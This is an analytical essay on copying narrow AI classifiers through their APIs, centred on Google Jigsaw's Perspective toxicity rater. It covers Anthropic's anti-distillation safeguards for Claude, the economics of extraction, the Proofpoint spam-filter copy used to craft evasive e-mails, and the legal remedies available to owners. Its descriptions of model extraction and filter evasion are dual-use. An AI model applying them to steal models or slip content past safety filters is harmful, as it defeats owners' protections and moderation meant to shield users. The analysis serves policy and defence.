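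Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published in October, reports early evidence that new methods for protecting its own model, Claude, had reduced the data harvested by copiers by around 90 to 99 per cent. The figure refers to Claude's reasoning, the text that the model writes before its final answer, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). In February 2026, Anthropic had named the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax as the source of the campaigns that used 24,000 accounts. In June it accused Alibaba of an even larger campaign, as Uren (2026) reports in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*.

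*Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a report by 许 for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes Anthropic's measures against copying. In Anthropic's tests, a copy trained on Claude's full reasoning solved 80.4 per cent of a set of programming problems, compared with 71.8 per cent for one trained on summaries. Anthropic therefore restricted access to the reasoning and built a classifier that blocks attempts to extract it, with a false-alarm rate below 0.1 per cent. It also banned tens of thousands of accounts and began charging for blocked requests. Some developers had to change their software, and Anthropic gave up revenue on trillions of tokens (words or parts of words) that copiers would have paid for.

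Most of this reduction could not be achieved for a toxicity rater. Anthropic could withhold the reasoning because most customers mainly want the final answer, but a toxicity rater produces only a score, which customers and copiers both need. Requests for Claude's hidden reasoning can also be recognised by their wording, whereas a copier's request to score a comment looks like any other customer's. Bans and charges would also work on a classifier's API, but the owner would first need a reason to suspect the account.

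## What copying does to the value of a public narrow model

A narrow classifier can be valuable to its owner in four ways. Customers may pay a fee for each answer. The decision rule may be worth keeping secret, as in a spam filter that works better while spammers don't know what it looks for. The owner may have labelled data and staff to keep the model up to date. And if enough people use the same classifier, it becomes a shared measure for comparing results. A copy can take away some of the fees and much of the secrecy, but it doesn't include the data or the staff.

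### When a copy is cheaper than the fees

Suppose a customer expects to make N calls to an API at a price of p dollars each. Paying for them costs pN. A customer who makes a copy instead pays pq for the q queries in the transfer set, spends T on training and loses L through the copy's errors. The two options cost the same when

pN = pq + T + L.

Dividing by p gives the break-even point:

N = q + (T + L)/p.

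In an invented example, an API charges $0.001 a call, copying its model takes 100,000 queries and $100 of training, and the copy's errors cost nothing. The queries cost $100, so the copy costs $200 in total, which would have bought 200,000 calls. A customer who expects to make more calls than that saves money by copying. The table shows how the break-even point moves when one figure changes.

| Case | Break-even number of calls |
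|---|---|
| Figures above | 200,000 |
| 500 queries instead of 100,000 | 100,500 |
| Price of $0.0001 a call | 1,100,000 |
| Errors that cost $1,000 in total | 1,200,000 |
| Twelve versions of the target, each copied from scratch | 2,400,000 |
| $10,000 for an engineer's time | 10,200,000 |

The number of queries matters less than the other costs. A defence that forces the copier to send twice as many queries raises the break-even point only from 200,000 calls to 300,000. Some customers don't pay extra for the queries. A newspaper that needed scores for 100,000 comments anyway can save the answers and train on them, and its copy pays for itself after another 100,000 calls.

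Updates are a greater obstacle, because a copier who wants to keep up with the target has to pay again for each version. The twelvefold figure applies if the copier starts afresh every time. If adjusting the old copy took a tenth of the original queries and training cost, the copier would break even on the first copy and eleven updates at 420,000 calls.

The loss from errors usually isn't a fixed sum, since a customer who uses the copy more runs into more of its errors. Let e be the extra share of calls on which the copy is wrong, compared with the target, and c the cost of each extra error. Then L = ecN, and the break-even point is

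N = (pq + T)/(p − ec).

The sentiment copy that Krishna and colleagues trained on Wikipedia text was 1.7 percentage points less accurate than its target. With e = 0.017 and errors that cost 3 cents each, the break-even point rises to about 408,000 calls. If errors cost 6 cents each, ec is larger than the price of a call and copying never saves money. A moderator on $20 an hour earns 6 cents in about 11 seconds, so a newspaper that has to correct each extra mistake by hand may be better off paying the fee. A researcher who only wants the average toxicity of a million posts can tolerate more errors, provided they aren't all in the same direction.

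The equation also shows the limit on what the owner can charge. If the copier's only costs are the queries, $100 of computing and $10,000 for an engineer, a customer who expects to make ten million calls will pay up to about $0.001 per call, or $10,200 in total. A customer who expects to make a hundred million calls will pay up to about $0.0001 per call, or roughly $10,000 in total. The owner can't charge such customers much more in total than the cost of making a copy, however much they use the service.

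When an API is free, p is zero, so copying the model saves no fees, however many calls a user makes. Leong and colleagues copied Perspective, which is free, to save time.

### Rivals that cost nothing

Customers can also leave for a free alternative without copying anything. OpenAI's moderation model is free to use, subject to a rate limit. According to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), the model accepts text and images and returns an overall flag, plus a flag and a score for each category of harm.

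The model performs better on some categories than others. OpenAI measured its performance on each by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is high when a classifier can find most of the harmful texts without flagging many harmless ones. A perfect classifier gets 1. The model got 0.950 for sexual content and 0.832 for harassment, but only 0.637 for harassment that includes threats. A company that sold a good threat detector could therefore still find customers.

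How much those customers would pay depends on how much better the paid classifier is than the free one. If the free one makes mistakes on three more comments in every hundred, and each mistake costs 2 cents, the paid one is worth at most 0.06 cents a call. That is less than the 0.1 cents in the example above, so the owner would have to lower the price to compete with the free classifier even if nobody could copy the model.

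General language models are also an alternative to a public narrow model, because a customer can describe the task in a prompt instead of training a classifier. Dai and colleagues used ChatGPT this way to detect hate speech. Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma, which anyone can download, are language models adapted to check content against a written policy. A forum that bans spoilers or medical advice can write that into the policy, while Perspective's customers had to accept Jigsaw's definition of toxicity.

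The free tools also have drawbacks. Hartmann and colleagues object that OpenAI may change the model behind its moderation service without changing the name, and that letting people write their own policy leaves the definition of harm to whoever writes the prompt. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative to Perspective, covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's 18. A paid service could still compete by keeping its versions fixed and covering more languages, though few customers may need either.

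### Secrecy and the Proofpoint case

Copying does more damage when people are trying to evade the classifier. Proofpoint, an e-mail security company, sells a filter that gives each message a spam score. The filter wrote its scores into the headers, the technical lines that accompany an e-mail. In *Proofpoint Functional Extraction* (2019), Pearce and Landers describe how they collected scored messages and trained a copy of the filter on them.

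The case was officially recorded as a security flaw, CVE-2019-20634, in March 2020. According to NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, an attacker could study such a copy and use what they learned to write malicious e-mails that got better scores. Proofpoint had no public API for this purpose, but the scores had gone out with the e-mails.

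INCIBE's *CVE-2019-20634* (2020), from Spain's national cyber-security institute, lists the vulnerability's severity as 3.7 out of 10 (low), or 4.3 (medium) on an older version of the scale. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) also rates it 3.7. Its rating counts a minor loss of confidential information and no other harm to the product, so it doesn't measure the damage a malicious e-mail could do after getting through.

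Proofpoint argued that the copy was of little use to an attacker because it reproduced an interim score that the product didn't use directly to block spam, and because the company updated its spam rules every five minutes. Most customers also used a newer engine that adjusted its scoring continuously and separately for each recipient. Proofpoint had an interest in playing down the flaw, and it gave no figure for how much the scores changed with each update. A copy could still be useful if the updates changed the details of the scoring but not its broad patterns. Still, as the reply indicates, the filter was protected because no single score decided what happened to a message.

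Proofpoint also told customers that they could remove the scores from the headers without making the filter less effective. The owner of a toxicity rater can't hide its scores so easily, because customers use the rater to get them.

The owner of a public toxicity rater has much less secrecy to lose from copying than a bank has from a leak of fraud scores it never shows applicants. Anyone who wants to get an abusive comment past the rater can already send versions of the comment to the API and look at the scores. A copy lets them do this faster and without the owner noticing, but the owner gave up most of the secrecy by opening the API.

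### Upkeep and the end of Perspective

A copy reproduces a classifier as it was when the copier collected the scores. It doesn't include the human ratings, the people who collected them or any later improvements. Slurs and coded insults change, and Hartmann and colleagues accept that Jigsaw had good reason to keep retraining Perspective. A copier can retrain the copy on new human ratings, but this makes it a separate classifier, which may be more accurate than Perspective and match its scores less closely.

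Jigsaw will stop this work when it closes the service on 31 December 2026. In its closure notice, Jigsaw attributes the decision to developments in AI, lower demand for a standalone tool of this kind and a shift in its own mission to new challenges. It will not help customers move to another service, though it mentions various tools inspired by Perspective.

Jigsaw cited general models and newer moderation tools as its reasons, not copying. Because the service was free, copying could hardly have reduced Jigsaw's revenue. Jigsaw may not have given all its reasons, but there is no evidence that copies did any harm in this case.

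Although demand is lower, Hartmann and colleagues argue that the need for independent measurement of toxicity has grown. The European Union's Digital Services Act and Britain's Online Safety Act impose duties that depend on measuring harmful content, while platforms have cut their moderation staff and restricted researchers' access to data. It is hard to find someone to pay for this measurement. Jigsaw offered Perspective for free, which attracted users and left them without an alternative when Jigsaw withdrew. Hartmann and colleagues want several institutions to fund a successor, so that no single one can end it by leaving.

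### What researchers lose

Perspective's standing came partly from how many people used it. Researchers who scored new comments with it could compare their results with earlier studies, and each new study made the next one more likely to use it. Besides the papers on language models, Hartmann and colleagues' collection includes 50 studies of online discussion that relied on Perspective's scores and 83 papers that evaluated Perspective, mostly as a baseline in research on detecting toxicity and hate speech.

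After the closure, nobody will be able to rerun these studies or add to them in the same way. If a company releases a language model in 2027, researchers won't be able to score its output with Perspective and add the model to an older ranking. They also won't be able to check whether a surprising result came from the comments or from a mistake in the scoring.

The snapshot that Hartmann and colleagues made in the summer of 2026 solves part of the problem. They sent 6.16 million records to the Perspective API and got scores for six attributes on 95.7 per cent of them. Most of the failures were in languages that Perspective doesn't support, such as Turkish and Finnish. The snapshot doesn't include the texts, so users have to get these from the original datasets and match them to the scores. Some texts from social media may no longer be available.

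Researchers can use the snapshot to look up the scores Perspective gave old texts, but to score a new text they need either the original model or a copy.

### Preserving a measure with a copy

The snapshot would make a good transfer set. It is more than 60 times the size of the one used to train the DeBERTa copy, and its licence allows anyone to reuse the scores if they credit the source. The scoring took about three months, so the scores are less likely to come from several versions of Perspective than scores collected over years. Nearly two million of the records come from Civil Comments, so a copy should be weaker on other languages and kinds of text than on English comments.

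A preserved copy would have an advantage over the original because the copy's owner could give it a version number and leave it unchanged. Scores from 2027 and 2035 would then be comparable.

Whether a copy's errors matter depends on what researchers measure. Suppose Perspective would flag 1,000 of a language model's 10,000 outputs as toxic, and a copy agrees with it on 95 per cent of the outputs, so they differ on 500. If the copy misses 250 that Perspective would flag and flags 250 others, the measured toxicity rate is still 10 per cent. If it misses 400 and wrongly flags 100, the rate is 7 per cent. The copy can still rank language models in the same order as Perspective if this error is the same for every model. But Leong and colleagues noticed that their copy missed more toxicity in the output of some methods than others, which could put models in the wrong order.

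A copy would let auditors ask new questions about the old classifier, such as whether it would have deleted posts in a particular dialect from a company's training data. They would have to test the copy separately on each group they wanted to study, because the copy of HateBERT reproduced individual scores before it reproduced the gap between groups. For these tests, they can use snapshot records kept out of the copy's training.

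Auditors could also examine the copy's weights to see which words raise a score. This would explain the copy's behaviour but only suggest an explanation for Perspective's, because two models can give the same answers for different reasons. Auditors couldn't learn from either model who rated the comments or what instructions the raters followed. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the lack of this information is why researchers could measure Perspective's biases but not trace their causes.

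Preserving the measure also preserves its faults. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study in which Perspective gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. In another, no threshold made its scores agree well with human judgements of incivility in tweets by members of the US Congress, and the best F1 score was 0.33 out of 1. Developers had used Perspective both to filter training text and to grade the resulting models, so its errors could go unnoticed at both stages. Hartmann and colleagues therefore recommend using the snapshot only for comparisons with the past. For new evaluations, they prefer human labels where possible, or calibrated classifiers with public weights. The same advice makes sense for a copy.

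The best way to preserve Perspective would be for Jigsaw to publish it. Hartmann and colleagues have asked for the model versions for each language, the instructions to annotators and the remaining score distributions, and think this would cost Jigsaw very little. There is a precedent in Dynabench, a research tool for testing language models, which moved from Meta to the non-profit MLCommons in 2022. The objection that publishing a filter's weights helps people evade it is much weaker once the service has closed. If Jigsaw keeps the weights private, a copy is the closest substitute.

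### What the terms of service forbid

An owner who wants to stop copying by legal means can start with the contract. Google's general API terms forbid users to build an application that works substantially like the API and offer it to others. They also forbid users to reverse engineer an API or try to extract its source code. The first rule appears to target resellers, and less clearly covers a separate model trained on saved answers, especially one the copier uses privately. The second could cover such a model if a court interpreted reverse engineering broadly, although the copy contains none of Google's source code.

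Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* are much more explicit. They prohibit users from developing models that compete with the service and from trying to "extract or replicate" any part of it, including the underlying models. Similar wording would help the owner of a narrow classifier who wants to forbid copying.

A contract normally binds only those who have agreed to it, and someone who trains a copy on published scores may never have accepted the API's terms. The DeBERTa copy, for example, was apparently trained on scores that another team had collected.

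Contract claims have become more promising in the United States. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 over the alleged collection of its users' posts to train Claude. In 2026, a federal court ruled that federal copyright law did not displace Reddit's state-law claims and sent the case back to state court, according to Mondaq's *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims Not Preempted by Federal Copyright Act*. The ruling didn't decide whether Anthropic had broken a contract, but it means a model's owner may be able to sue over its terms of use even where copyright law doesn't help. The owner would still have to prove a loss, which is difficult if the API is free.

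### Copyright and patents

Copyright is poorly suited to protecting a classifier's answers. Karim (2026), in *Stealing the mind of a machine*, asks whether distillation is theft or merely learning if copyright doesn't protect an AI's outputs. That question is hard to answer for an essay written by a language model but easier for a toxicity score, because a number such as 0.87 contains no creative expression.

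The leading case about training a competing tool involved much richer material. Ross Intelligence, a legal research start-up, trained its system with Westlaw headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters adds to court decisions. According to the ABA Journal, a judge ruled in February 2025 that using 2,243 headnotes infringed copyright and was not fair use. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, heard the case in June 2026 and later ruled against Ross. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the court stressed that the case was not about generative AI, but that copyright lawyers expect others to test its reasoning in generative AI cases.

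According to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model on Copyrighted Content Is Fair Use*, Thomson Reuters argued on appeal that Ross could have built its product from the court opinions it already had, and that Ross sold the product as a cheaper replacement for Westlaw. The owner of a copied classifier could make the same complaints. But the owner of a toxicity rater, for example, would have only a list of scores to point to, whereas Thomson Reuters could point to passages its editors had written.

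Patents would in principle offer stronger protection, because they apply even to someone who discovers the invention independently, but Quinn Emanuel's *Emerging AI Legal Risks* (2026) explains why they are hard to get. In *Recentive Analytics v. Fox*, a 2025 case about using machine learning to plan television schedules, a US appeals court held that applying ordinary machine learning to a new kind of data is not patentable without an improvement to the technique. A toxicity rater made by training a standard encoder on comments would probably fail that test. Owners therefore tend to rely on trade secrets.

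### Trade secrets and mass collection

A trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect. The weights of a private classifier can easily qualify. It is less certain that someone who uses the classifier's public answers to work out how it behaves has taken the secret unlawfully.

The closest precedent is the Eleventh Circuit's *Compulife Software, Inc. v. Newman* (2024), which concerned life insurance quotes. Compulife had a private database of insurance rates and let anyone get unlimited quotes on its website. Competitors used a program to collect between 3 million and 43.5 million quotes and put them on their own sites. The trial court awarded Compulife about $184,000 in compensation and twice that in punitive damages, and the appeals judges upheld that part of the judgment. They accepted that the collection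 as a whole could be a trade secret even though each quote was public. They didn't know what share of the database the competitors had taken, but it was enough to threaten Compulife's business.

The same judges wrote that scraping, the automatic collection of data from websites, "may be perfectly legitimate". But these competitors had copied the arrangement of Compulife's code to collect the quotes, which the court considered deceptive and counted against them. One of them had also lied to Compulife to get its software.

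Tishler (2026), in *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, thinks a court could easily apply the case to distillation. In an earlier ruling in the same dispute, the Eleventh Circuit reasoned in 2020 that Compulife allowed the public to take as many quotes as a human could, and that a robot could take far more. McCarthy, in *A Closer Look at a Troubling Anti-Scraping Ruling from Spring*, criticised that decision as the first by a federal appeals court in more than five years to expand liability for scraping websites.

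The comparison with a robot works less well for an API, which exists so that programs can use it. A copier's 90,000 requests would be well within a large customer's normal use. Each of Compulife's quotes came from the rates in its database, so its competitors were collecting the database's contents. A toxicity score, by contrast, contains none of the classifier's weights, and a trained copy has different weights. The owner would have to persuade a court that the secret was the classifier's overall behaviour, which the owner had already been showing to customers.

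The copier's best defence is that US law permits reverse engineering. Someone who buys a product and takes it apart to see how it works has not stolen a trade secret. Bloomberg Government's *AI Will Force Trade Secret Calculus Shift, Escalate Tactics* applies the same rule to piecing together public information. Tishler sees arguments on both sides, because an owner who offers only an API has chosen not to hand over the product, and a user who agreed not to copy it is in a weaker position than an ordinary buyer. As of May 2026, Tishler knew of no published decision on whether copying a model through its API is misappropriation.

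Even after a favourable ruling, the owner would have trouble proving that a defendant copied the model. Tishler imagines a defendant who admits to collecting a model's answers but claims to have used them only to check another model. This defence would be particularly plausible for a toxicity rater, because researchers regularly used Perspective's scores to evaluate language models. Someone who downloads a finished copy is even further removed from the copying. Their liability may depend on whether they had reason to know where the copy came from.

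### Copying or training one's own

On one view, an owner who opens a narrow classifier to the public gives it away, because its answers are enough to reproduce its behaviour. On the opposing view, copying is seldom worth the trouble, since anyone able to train a good copy could train a good classifier of their own.

The cost of copying favours the first view. Krishna and colleagues estimated that the queries for their sentiment copy would cost $62, and the HateBERT copy took only about 500 queries. Human labels cost more. Xu and colleagues estimated that labelling financial texts costs about 5 cents each, enough to buy 50 API answers at $0.001.

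But human labels can be better value even when they cost more. On those financial texts, a model trained on $98 worth of human labels was 7.9 percentage points more accurate than the best copy. Someone with 100,000 texts to classify would avoid about 7,900 errors, paying little more than a cent for each, even if the copy's training data had been free.

For toxicity, a competitor can also avoid most of the labelling cost. The Civil Comments collection includes human ratings, and classifiers trained on such data can be downloaded for free. A competitor who copies Perspective copies its mistakes about identity terms, and copying a different service might lead to a legal dispute. Training on the public ratings avoids such a dispute, but those ratings have their own biases.

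Perspective's history is consistent with this. Anyone could download the DeBERTa copy, but its page showed only 124 downloads in a month, while the API handled hundreds of millions of requests a day. This is weak evidence about paid services, because Perspective charged no fee that customers could avoid by using a copy.

The second view is less convincing when the inputs are easy to get but the judgements aren't. Anyone can collect e-mails, for example, but a large provider also trains its spam filter on reports from millions of customers. A newcomer can't buy those reports, and the filter's scores are the closest substitute. Copying is also necessary when the aim is to reproduce one particular classifier. An auditor can't use a model trained from scratch, however accurate, to find out how Perspective would have treated a comment.
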